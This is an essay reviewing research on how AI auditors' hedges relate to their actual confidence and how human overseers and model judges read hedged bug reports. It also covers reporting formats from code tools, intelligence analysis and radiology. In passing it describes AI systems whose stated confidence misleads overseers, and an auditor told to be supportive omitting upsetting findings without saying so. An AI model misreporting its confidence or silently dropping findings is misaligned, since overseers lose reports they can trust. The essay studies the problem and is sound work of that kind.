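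Even the ranking of phrases by accuracy changed between question sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. A phrase that went with more accurate answers than another in law questions often didn't in medical ones. A phrase's accuracy mostly followed the difficulty of the questions, as happens when a model keeps using the same phrases at about the same rate as questions get harder. Similarly, a glossary of an auditor's hedges based on one company's web code could mislead an overseer reading audits of a different kind of software.

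A model may consistently use "probably" for a particular level of confidence and still be wrong about the facts, so accuracy is a demanding standard for hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore compared hedges with internal confidence. To measure this confidence, they asked 13 models the same questions repeatedly and checked how often the new answers contradicted a given sentence. They defined a phrase's meaning as the average internal confidence of the sentences that contained it.

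The result was similar. Depending on the model, a phrase's meaning was off by 8 to 16 points on new questions from the same set, and by 12 to 29 points on other sets. The rank correlation for the order of the phrases was 0.68 or more for most models, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it held steady for one small model. Most of the models they rechecked used hedging to mark lower confidence, but did not reliably use different hedges for different levels of confidence.

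The phrases also had similar meanings, even though the models' internal confidence ranged from near zero to near certainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest errors across question sets, but also one of the narrowest spreads of meaning. A small error is easy to achieve, and not very informative, when every phrase means nearly the same thing.

These results give an overseer reason to read an AI auditor's hedges only coarsely. The presence of a hedge may indicate doubt, but the choice of "possibly" over "probably" indicates little unless someone has checked that auditor on that kind of code. Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when uncertain, so even this coarse signal may be weaker in reports written without that instruction, and hedges added out of politeness would weaken it further.

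### How much is lost in putting confidence into words

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the main measures of confidence by giving 23 open models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options were best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges, and finally the numerical confidence ratings that the models gave when asked.

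The models tended to give round numbers such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Some gave confidence below 25% in their chosen answer, although there were only four options. Putting confidence into words also seemed to make the models' internal option probabilities less calibrated. The expected calibration error of those probabilities was 0.11 when the models simply answered and 0.28 when they also had to express their confidence in words.

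Terranova and colleagues also asked native speakers how confident various hedged answers sounded. English speakers gave each answer a range that averaged about 23 points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the weakest phrases than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers heard less in the strongest. Translating an audit report could therefore change how confident it sounds, even if the translator kept every hedge.

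The advantage of internal probabilities may not carry over to error reports. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, but an auditor can describe the same bug in thousands of ways, so a low probability for its sentence may only mean that it could have used other words. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let some of the models write freely, hedges were slightly better calibrated (ECE 0.49) than the average token probability (ECE 0.54), though both were poor. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

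A probe avoids the problem of wording because it doesn't use the text. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that probes of two families of reasoning models had almost no calibration error, while the confidence the same models stated was systematically too high and distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. This is good evidence that models contain useful information that their words don't convey. However, the comparison favours the probe, because researchers train it on answers they have already marked, while the model gets no such help in stating its confidence.

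### Hesitancy without grounds

A hedge that neither expresses doubt nor spares anyone's feelings may be an empty habit. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) proposes a way to measure something similar, which he calls performed hesitancy. These are phrases that sound uncertain without specifying what is uncertain. Some appeal to complexity, such as "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". Others allude to a condition without stating it, such as "from a certain perspective". Bakhshi contrasts these with "genuine" markers, such as "probably", "we measured" and "judging by the biopsy results".

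He applied the measure to 225 argumentative essays, a third of them by experts, a third by other people and a third by four language models. The models' essays had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice the rate in the experts' essays (0.057) and the other people's (0.058). They also had 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, fewer than the experts' essays (0.283) but more than the other people's (0.182).

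The measure detects a difference in style, but it doesn't show that the models had no doubts. Bakhshi never measured their confidence, and a model could write "deeply nuanced" about a question it answered differently from one run to the next. His instructions may also have encouraged such phrases, since they told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human authors were writing magazine articles and blog posts. Bakhshi thinks the instruction made the models perform less hesitancy, but it could as easily have made them perform more. He also doesn't report checking the automated labels against human ones.

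The measure can't separate politeness from habit either. It counts "might" and "may" as signs of real doubt, so it would misread an auditor that is 90% sure but writes "this might be a bug". A researcher can detect politeness by changing who will read the report and checking whether the hedging changes. To tell habit from doubt, the researcher can also compare findings that the model holds with different levels of confidence. Epistemic hedges should become rarer as confidence rises, while habitual ones should not.

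Bakhshi's list is still useful for editing. Calling the login code "nuanced" in an audit report gives the overseer nothing to check, whatever the reason for choosing that word.

### The little evidence from bug reports and reviews

Few studies test the calibration of AI critics, and most of those test numerical confidence scores rather than wording. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) describes calibration as underexplored in software engineering generally.

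*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that AI systems judging other models' answers, a task close to critique, were significantly more confident than their accuracy justified. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found a similar problem in models that review scientific papers. When the models saw only an abstract, they reported confidence from 0.5 to 1.0 in the scores they predicted. When they saw the full paper, nearly all their confidence values fell between 0.7 and 1.0, however far off the scores were, so an editor could hardly use those values to decide which reviews to trust.

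The closest evidence on finding bugs comes from Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*. They trained seven code models to label functions as vulnerable or clean, or to identify the kind of defect they contained, and tested 13 measures of uncertainty. Even the better measures did little to separate right from wrong among the most confident predictions, which an overseer would be most inclined to accept unchecked. Standard corrections often improved calibration but did not consistently help in choosing which predictions to accept, which makes sense because they mostly rescale the numbers without changing their order. These models output only a label and a probability, so the study provides no evidence about hedges.

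Results are more hopeful for models that judge proposed fixes. In *EET* (2026), a model scored its confidence in software patches from 0 to 100. Patches that scored above 90 passed their tests between 63.6% and 92.6% of the time, depending on the system, while those below 40 passed only 8.7% to 13.8% of the time. *EET* calls the scores reasonably well calibrated. That description is generous for the system with the 63.6% pass rate, but the scores clearly ranked good patches above bad ones.

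In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected nearly everything needed to test calibration across whole audits. They had coding agents search 20 software projects for bugs and attach a confidence score to every finding. A panel of AI judges then checked a sample of the findings and judged 85% of them valid. The panel agreed with a human grader on 93% of the findings that both could settle. But the researchers don't compare the confidence scores with the verdicts in their main analysis. The 85% figure alone isn't enough to judge the scores, because an agent that gave every finding a score of 85% would be calibrated on average but wouldn't help anyone choose between findings.

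Paina and colleagues report one signal that doesn't depend on a model's wording or on asking it for a confidence score. They ran the same audit ten times with GPT-5.6 Luna. In a typical run, 7.0% of the findings matched bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, compared with 10.5% of the findings that appeared in all ten runs. Most of the unmatched findings were real bugs too, so this shows that repeated findings are more likely to matter to maintainers, not necessarily that they are more likely to be true. Still, an overseer who can't tell whether "you may want to double-check this condition" is polite or uncertain could run the audit again and see whether the model reports the same problem.

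## How overseers read hedged reports from AI

An overseer who can't tell whether "possibly" is polite or uncertain still has to act on the finding or ignore it. Suppose an AI auditor reports a defect the day before a software release. Delaying the release to fix it costs 40 hours of work. Shipping costs nothing extra if the auditor is wrong, and 60 hours if it is right. If the defect has a probability *p* of being real, shipping costs 60*p* hours on average, so the overseer should delay when

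60*p* > 40, or *p* > 0.67.

The auditor is 90% confident and well calibrated, but it writes "possibly" to spare the developer's feelings. The overseer takes the word to mean 55%, much like the French participants who thought their doctor was unsure. At 55%, the expected loss from shipping appears to be 33 hours, less than the 40 hours lost to a delay, so the overseer ships. The true expected loss is 54 hours, 14 more than the delay.

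This misreading matters only because the threshold lies between 55% and 90%. If the defect would cost more or less than 60 hours, the overseer may make the same decision at either reading:

| Cost of the defect | Threshold | Decision at 90% | Decision at 55% | Expected loss from the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 hours | 0.95 | Ship | Ship | None |
| 60 hours | 0.67 | Delay | Ship | 14 hours |
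| 100 hours | 0.40 | Delay | Delay | None |

The overseer therefore doesn't need to recover the auditor's exact number. An overseer who recognised the tact and read "possibly" as 74% would be 16 points too low, but would still be right to delay. The same reading would be a mistake if the auditor meant 55%, because the overseer would spend 40 hours to avoid an expected loss of 33.

A quick check reduces the harm from misreading a hedge. Suppose five hours of work would settle whether the defect is real. An overseer who puts the probability at 55% will check first, because the expected loss is 5 + 0.55 × 40 = 27 hours, less than for either shipping or delaying. Since the defect is actually 90% likely, the expected loss from checking is 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41 hours, only one hour more than delaying at once. But checking two hundred hedged findings this way would take a thousand hours, so overseers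 have to accept or dismiss many of them on the wording alone.

### Hedges on wrong moves and correct ones

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how hedges affect people's judgments of whether an AI is right. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one from 24 similar-looking pieces. The person can't see the AI's pieces or board, so they must judge from the AI's message whether it picked the right one.

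The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 adults living in Britain, who took the role of the person giving instructions. For each move, participants rated how confident the AI sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

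| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
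| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. Adding a description lowered acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57%, and adding well-placed hedges lowered it further to 36%, so hedges account for about half of the total drop. People accepted 34% of the wrong moves that carried a hedge, compared with 59% when the same moves had only a description. Acceptance of correct moves did not fall significantly.

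A working AI could not place hedges this well, because the researchers used the right answers to decide where to put them. In the more realistic version, they asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. So 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, and hedges placed at random would have done almost as well. On these moves, the model's elicited confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong (AUROC 0.50).

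Acceptance of the 13 correct moves fell from 87% to 49% when they carried a hedge. Acceptance of the 29 wrong moves fell less, from 57% to 41%. Poelitz and colleagues did not test the first drop separately. The second was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22), and neither was the 18-point drop across all correct moves (*p* = 0.09). The evidence that placement matters is firmer, because the gap between people's acceptance of correct and wrong moves was significantly smaller, by 27 points, with the model's own hedges than with perfectly placed ones.

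A politeness hedge would probably act like these misplaced hedges. Its placement depends on the developer's feelings, so it falls on both real and false findings. An auditor that softened its most serious findings the most, even when it was sure of them, would do worse than one that hedged at random, because it would hedge mainly the findings that the overseer should accept. If overseers reacted as people did to the 13 correct moves, they would act on 49 of every 100 real bugs instead of 87.

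In the puzzle study, seeing the board helped participants tell right moves from wrong ones about as well as perfectly placed hedges did, and it barely changed how confident the AI sounded. Attaching a failing input to a finding could help an overseer judge the finding in the same way. Participants judged recorded moves and could not continue the game, so the figures describe what they said they would do.

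### When doubt helps and when emphasis harms

An earlier experiment found that hedges could help even when they had no connection to accuracy. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. Some of them saw hedges in half of the answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

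First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people agree with the system less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that accuracy rose because people relied less on wrong answers.

These hedges may have helped because participants could follow links and consult any other source, which the puzzle participants couldn't do, and because the system was wrong half the time, so doubting it did little harm. A polite hedge could also prompt a useful check if the overseer has time for one. But if nine out of ten of an auditor's findings are real, an overseer who doubts them all will mostly delay or block findings that deserve action.

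In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues gave each of 800 people one AI explanation of whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. Most explanations contained a planted error, such as a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The wording was hedged ("might", "possibly"), neutral, or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that").

| Tone | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
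|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the explanation sounded confident, but their trust in the system stayed about the same. A company that surveyed its overseers only about trust would have missed the change. The percentages also cover explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues report that the drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests readers overlooked some real errors too.

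Hedged and neutral explanations differed by only 3.4 points, well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Overseers may therefore check a report almost as carefully when an auditor writes "this is a bug" instead of "this is possibly a bug", but "this is definitely a bug" may discourage them from checking. Moral explanations are harder to check than code, so tone may matter less when a developer can run the program.

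### The same phrase in two languages

Readers also respond strongly to small differences between hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on 0% of answers that began with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began with "I am certain it's". Since models do not reliably match their hedges to their confidence, an overseer may treat a "pretty sure" finding and a "certain" finding very differently even when the auditor was equally confident in both.

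Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether the same person reacts differently to an AI's wording in another language. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people bilingual in that language and English. Participants saw difficult geography questions in both languages, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

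People relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. Hedges are more common in Japanese, and GPT-4o's output matched this pattern. When the researchers asked it to express its certainty in Japanese, 59% of the expressions it used were weak phrases. Readers who expect hedges may see less doubt in each one.

But reliance on confident phrases was also higher in Japanese, at 79% compared with 66% in English, so the difference can't be explained only by readers discounting hedges. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded confident. The chance that someone would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer was about 7% in English (0.66 × 0.11) and about 12% in Japanese (0.79 × 0.15). An international company can't assume that wording tested on its English-speaking developers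 will work the same way elsewhere.

### What happens when the hedge is polite

All these experiments changed how certain the AI sounded, but none gave the AI a reason to be polite or asked people to read criticism of their own work. They therefore don't show whether people expect tact from an AI critic. If developers do expect it, they may read a polite "possibly" as something like 74%, and the hedge would do less harm than the misplaced hedges in the puzzle. If they expect machines to be blunt, they will probably take the hedge literally, and it could do just as much harm.

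The experiments also don't show whether an overseer acts differently when the critic adds a compliment or an apology without hedging the claim. The more apologetic diagnosis letters did not noticeably change readers' estimates, but those readers knew a person had written them.

### Model judges that penalise doubt

In many systems, the overseer is another model. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers, without changing the facts, influenced five models used as judges. In one task, the judge used the official answer to a question to decide whether a model's answer was correct. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction.

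| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Correct answers accepted, hedged | Correct response chosen, both plain | Correct response chosen, only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

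The first two columns cover answers written by GPT-4. Four of the five judges rejected hedged correct answers more often than unhedged ones, even though they had the official answer. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, but it also chose the correct response less often when only that response was hedged.

Hedging can reverse a comparison between two systems. As a judge, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, that rate fell to 22.8%. A company that used such a judge to choose between two code auditors could easily pick the less accurate one because it hedged less.

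Hedging hardly affected nine human judges, who were right about 87.3% of the plain answers and 87.0% of the hedged ones. This is consistent with the puzzle study, because the judges could compare each answer with the official one and didn't need to rely on the hedge. A human overseer reading a bug report seldom has an official answer, so they may be as easily misled as the puzzle participants.

The judges in that study date from 2023 and 2024, but newer models show a similar pattern. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored differently worded versions of the same scientific papers. All three gave lower scores when the researchers added hedges to a confidently worded version (*p* < 0.001). Adding emphatic words to a heavily hedged version also lowered scores, so emphasis did not offset the hedges. Removing the emphatic words from the confident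 version made a significant difference only to Claude's scores, which were lower without them.

Models are also still affected by irrelevant changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of such biases, including sensitivity to the order and sentiment of the answers. The median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts out of 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

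A model may also rate a report's confidence differently than a person would. Liu and Cohan found that models' ratings of how decisive a text sounded correlated with people's ratings at only 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. If a model triages an auditor's findings before a person sees them, it may remove a softened finding that the person would have taken seriously.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content, one worded more assertively. The assertive summary's chance of winning rose by 4 to 11 percentage points when the models gave a verdict directly, and by 8 to 14 points when they first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. A list of criteria therefore doesn't protect a judge from tone, perhaps because assertive writing also seems more fluent. Requiring a judge to record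 evidence first may reduce the effect.

The effect almost disappeared (0 to 2 points) when the judge had to write notes quoting the texts and then score the summaries using only those notes. But this method also made judges declare far more ties. Ties were correct for summaries with the same content, but a judge that often declares them could miss a real difference between two audit findings. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

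### Confident and hedged debaters

A debate judge compares two opposing arguments, so a hedge could harm the debater who uses it. Lee and colleagues found that a correct response lost comparisons more often when it was hedged and its rival was not. If debate judges react the same way, a debater that politely writes "my opponent may have overlooked a case" could lose to one that confidently defends the mistake.

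Direct evidence from debates is weaker. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes debates between two models about cause and effect, in which each model gave a confidence figure with its answer. The models were more likely to change their answers when their opponent was more confident. But confident opponents may have had better arguments, and the researchers could not tell whether the models were responding to the arguments or the figures. High confidence also did not always prevail, since debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with over 90% confidence.

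*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that agents with a more dominant tone can persuade others to accept a false argument. This explanation is based on selected cases, and the researchers did not measure the effect of tone by itself. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that text debates lack cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice, so agents must express their confidence in words or numbers. It adds that stating confidence doesn't ensure that other agents will use it properly.

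A judge can't reliably infer a debater's confidence from the quality of its argument. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model judge compared arguments a debater made for and against its earlier beliefs, and tended to rate those against as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A debater can evidently argue well for a claim it doesn't believe, so the judge needs some other indication of its confidence.

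None of these debate experiments gave a judge the same argument with and without hedges, so the idea that polite debaters lose is based mainly on tests of short answers.

### What developers act on in code reviews

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collected 54,713 code review comments that three AI agents had left on 341 open-source Python projects. It counted a comment as useful if a person marked it as resolved or said they had dealt with it.

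The best predictor of whether developers acted on a comment was whether it included replacement code they could apply directly. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments with such code and 64.6% of those without it. After accounting for other features of the comment, including the code raised the odds of action by 62%. Developers acted slightly less often on longer comments, especially when those comments reported functional defects. Citing a rule raised the odds by 14%, while clearer writing made almost no difference.

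Replacement code saves the developer work, which could explain the result. But agents may offer code mainly when the problem is easy to fix or when they are more certain of it. Cynthia and colleagues found the same pattern for functional defects and for issues such as naming and documentation, so trivial fixes are less likely to explain the whole result. They did not measure the agents' confidence.

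The researchers measured replacement code, length, relevance, clarity, conciseness and the type of explanation, but not tone, hedging or politeness. The study therefore can't show that developers ignore softly worded comments, or that wording makes no difference. All the measured features together predicted action only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58, so tone or other unmeasured factors could still have a large effect. Over four-fifths of the comments came from Copilot, and the same features predicted little for the other two agents.

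Developers' replies to unresolved comments were mostly about substance. In 112 of the 470 discussions that the researchers read, developers defended the code as an intentional choice, and in 67 they said that the agent was wrong. None of the researchers' ten categories concerned vague or overly polite wording. But only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply. A developer who skimmed "you may want to double-check this condition" and moved on would most likely have left no reply, and so no record of whether the wording was the reason.

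## Reporting confidence, severity and courtesy separately

The simplest way to stop courtesy from changing stated confidence is to give each its own place in the report. An auditor with one line for the probability and another for a kind remark doesn't need "may" to do both jobs. It could report the login bypass like this:

| Part of the report | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Finding | An attacker can log in to the live site by sending an empty token. |
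| Evidence | On the test server, a request with an empty token opened a customer's account. The audit did not cover the live site's gateway, which would stop the attack if it rejects empty tokens. |
| Probability | 90% |
| Severity | If the finding is real, it exposes every customer account. |
| Suggested check | Send the same request through the live gateway, using a dummy account. Time needed: five minutes. |
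| Courtesy | The rest of the module is clearly laid out, which made this quick to trace. |

The last line is friendly and doesn't address how likely the bug is. Similarly, when people writing diagnosis letters apologised to patients, readers' estimates of how likely the diagnosis was stayed about the same.

To fill in the table, the auditor also has to decide what the 90% refers to. The auditor is almost certain that the login check accepts empty tokens, because one worked on the test server. It is less sure about the live site, where the gateway could block them. "You may want to double-check this condition" could refer to either claim. The evidence line gives the reason for the remaining 10% of doubt, and the suggested check lets the overseer replace 90% with a figure close to 0% or 100% within five minutes.

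Software companies, intelligence agencies and hospitals already use parts of this format.

### Precision and severity in CodeQL

CodeQL, GitHub's bug-finding tool, runs queries that each search code for one kind of mistake. GitHub's *Query file metadata and alert message style guide* gives queries separate ratings for precision and severity. Precision ranges from low to very high and broadly indicates what share of a query's alerts are real. Security queries have a severity score from 0 to 10, and other queries are labelled as a recommendation, a warning or an error.

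GitHub's staff add the precision rating after testing the query. GitHub's *supported queries* tells contributors to run a new query on several large real projects and adjust its ratings to fit the results. Precision therefore reflects a query's past performance, and nobody lowers it to spare a particular developer. But every alert from a query gets the same rating, even if some are more doubtful than others. An AI auditor could report both its confidence in a finding and its record on that type of finding, for example "90%; 34 of the last 40 findings of this type were real."

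Programs can also filter by a rating that has its own field. Tweag (2025), a software consultancy, describes a rule in one of CodeQL's own configuration files that selects security queries with high or very high precision. A team that applied only this kind of rule to an AI auditor's findings would see fewer false alarms but would miss a flaw with a 30% chance of exposing every customer account. A safer filter would multiply the probability of each flaw by the harm it could cause.

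GitHub only partly separates likelihood from severity. It defines the severity of a non-security problem as the "likelihood" that an alert causes an actual problem, so a developer who sees "warning" can't tell whether the problem is mild or just less probable. The style guide cites no research on how developers interpret the ratings. The guide avoids the question of courtesy by requiring alert messages to describe the problem factually, without value judgements.

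### Labelled review comments

Conventional Comments is a format for feedback written by people that an AI reviewer could also follow. The reviewer starts each comment with a label such as "issue", "suggestion" or "nitpick", and can add whether it should block the change. The login finding would begin "issue (security, blocking)". The format also has a label for praise. Its guidance is to include at least one piece of sincere praise per review and to avoid false praise, which can do damage. This is good advice for the courtesy line in an audit report.

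The reviewer chooses all the labels, but none of them gives a probability. A reviewer who isn't sure that a problem exists should write "question" instead of "issue". That provides only two levels of confidence, and people also often ask questions to be polite. "Question: does this check handle empty tokens?" could come from an auditor that doesn't know the answer or from one that has already logged in with an empty token.

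The text after a label can be vague too. In the format's own security example, the reviewer is "a bit concerned" about some code and asks whether "we" could consider using a framework instead. The code's author learns that the comment is about security, but not how likely a security flaw is. Conventional Comments uses before-and-after examples to show the benefits of labels, but includes no test of whether readers understand labeled comments better.

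### Likelihood in intelligence reports

ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives American intelligence analysts seven levels of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). "Likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%, so the login finding would be "very likely". "Possibly" and "might" are not on the list. The directive also addresses self-protective hedging by telling analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce their risk of being wrong.

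Analysts can separately state a "confidence level", such as "high confidence", which in this directive describes how good the sources and reasoning behind a judgment are. They must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood.

In a 2019 paper, the National Intelligence University (2024) reports that senior readers struggled to understand this second scale of confidence levels, and that the rule about separate sentences "did not curtail the confusion". One reason is that the same factors, such as reliable sources, affect both scales. In the paper's deliberately nonsensical example, analysts say that an invasion is almost certain but that they have low confidence in this judgment. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default. A bug report can avoid these problems by giving one probability and describing the evidence instead of rating it.

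There is better evidence on how well readers understand the likelihood words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports. Some participants saw only the words. Others could open a table of the official percentages, hover over a word to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside it. Participants then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers meant.

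| What readers saw | Overlap with the official range, original measure | Overlap, revised measure | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range shown on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The original measure divided the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 15/25, or 60%, even though that range falls entirely within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data without penalising such precise answers. All the scores rose, but brackets still worked much better than a link or a hover.

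This is partly because only 47% of people with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. Readers of an audit report would probably be no more likely to consult an appendix explaining its probability words.

Numbers also help readers who know a different scale. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60–90% at NATO, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% at the UN's climate panel. A developer who knows one of these definitions could misread an auditor that uses another.

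### Certainty in radiology reports

Radiologists hedge for much the same reasons as other critics. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists real uncertainty, fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften the impact of findings. Some radiologists have proposed certainty lexicons, short lists of approved phrases, to make their wording more consistent.

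In *Communication in radiology*, 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors ranked common certainty terms by probability. Their agreement was low, with kappa values from 0.10 to 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers built a lexicon from the five most frequently chosen terms. Most participants supported having a lexicon, but that doesn't show that doctors would understand it.

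Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, give a better idea of how much information vague wording hides. They sorted 983 scan reports by wording and classed 152 as indeterminate, including those that said appendicitis "cannot be excluded". Two other radiologists reread these 152 reports without looking at the scans and agreed that 33 meant the patient did not have appendicitis. Only one of those 33 patients turned out to have it. More than a fifth of the indeterminate reports had therefore made a fairly clear negative result sound doubtful. The two readers may have drawn their own conclusions from the findings described in the reports, so this isn't proof of what the original radiologists believed.

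The researchers also tried a lexicon that assigns "possible", "probable" and the other terms using a few features of the scan, such as the width of the appendix, rather than the radiologist's overall judgment. This gave the terms distinct meanings. With a 7 mm cutoff, 19% of "possible" patients and 76% of "probable" ones had appendicitis. But that version put 28% of all patients in these two uncertain groups, compared with 15.5% in the original reports, and a 6 mm cutoff put 46% there. An auditor that set its probabilities with a short checklist could have the same problem, because the checklist would ignore other evidence that might settle the question.

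Radiology also offers a precedent for the suggested check. *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention* classifies recommendations for further scans as complete, ambiguous or conditional, regardless of how certain the diagnosis is. One example describes a shadow on the lung as "likely pneumonia" and recommends an X-ray in six to eight weeks, which counts as complete even though the diagnosis is uncertain. Two radiologists agreed on more than 90% of cases in every category, so people can judge consistently whether instructions are clear even when the diagnosis is in doubt.

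### What developers change in AI reviews

Some developers already adjust how AI reviewers present findings. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 there in July and August 2026. Of the 1,203 who answered a question about improving AI review, 26% had told the AI to change the length, tone or format of its comments.

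The survey combined these three changes in one answer, so the number who asked for a gentler tone could be much smaller. More than half (53%) found AI comments too long or complex at least half the time. Interviewees also wanted to avoid friction with the people whose code was under review. One let an AI reviewer post comments automatically until colleagues complained that it was "way too verbose", and now reads its output privately and decides what to pass on. In the survey, 11% had scaled back AI review after negative feedback.

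Developers did not think changing the comments helped much. Newman and colleagues estimated a 1% chance that a developer would rank it the most helpful strategy, compared with 29% for having authors run an AI review before asking for human review. Changing how findings were displayed, for example in a dashboard, did even worse, although only 10% had tried it. This is a reason not to expect too much from a new layout, though a dashboard can leave the wording of each finding as vague as before.

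Tact may also be less necessary than it used to be. More developers agreed (31%) than disagreed (12%) that authors take comments about their code less personally now that AI writes some of it. One interviewee said that reviewers can now blame the AI for their criticism, and authors can blame it for their code.

### When a tone setting removes a warning

Telling an AI to be brief or supportive could remove a warning along with the harshness. Newman and colleagues found that 54% of developers thought AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. They did not measure whether such instructions remove warnings, or report whether developers who had changed the tone or length were more likely to think comments missed important issues this often.

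If the same instruction governs both the search for bugs and the writing of the report, an auditor told to be supportive could easily search just as thoroughly but leave out the finding most likely to upset the developer. Language models do put less weight on being informative when told to make someone feel good.

Some presentation settings remove findings on purpose. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a course page on code review, includes sample instructions that limit a review to five "nits", or minor points, and ask for a count of the rest. This limit is sensible if the auditor judges severity correctly. But if it labels ten problems as nits, including the login bypass, and picks five at random to report, there is a 50% chance that the developer never reads about the bypass. With the count, the developer at least knows that some findings were left out, whereas an auditor told to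 "keep it short" might omit them without saying so.

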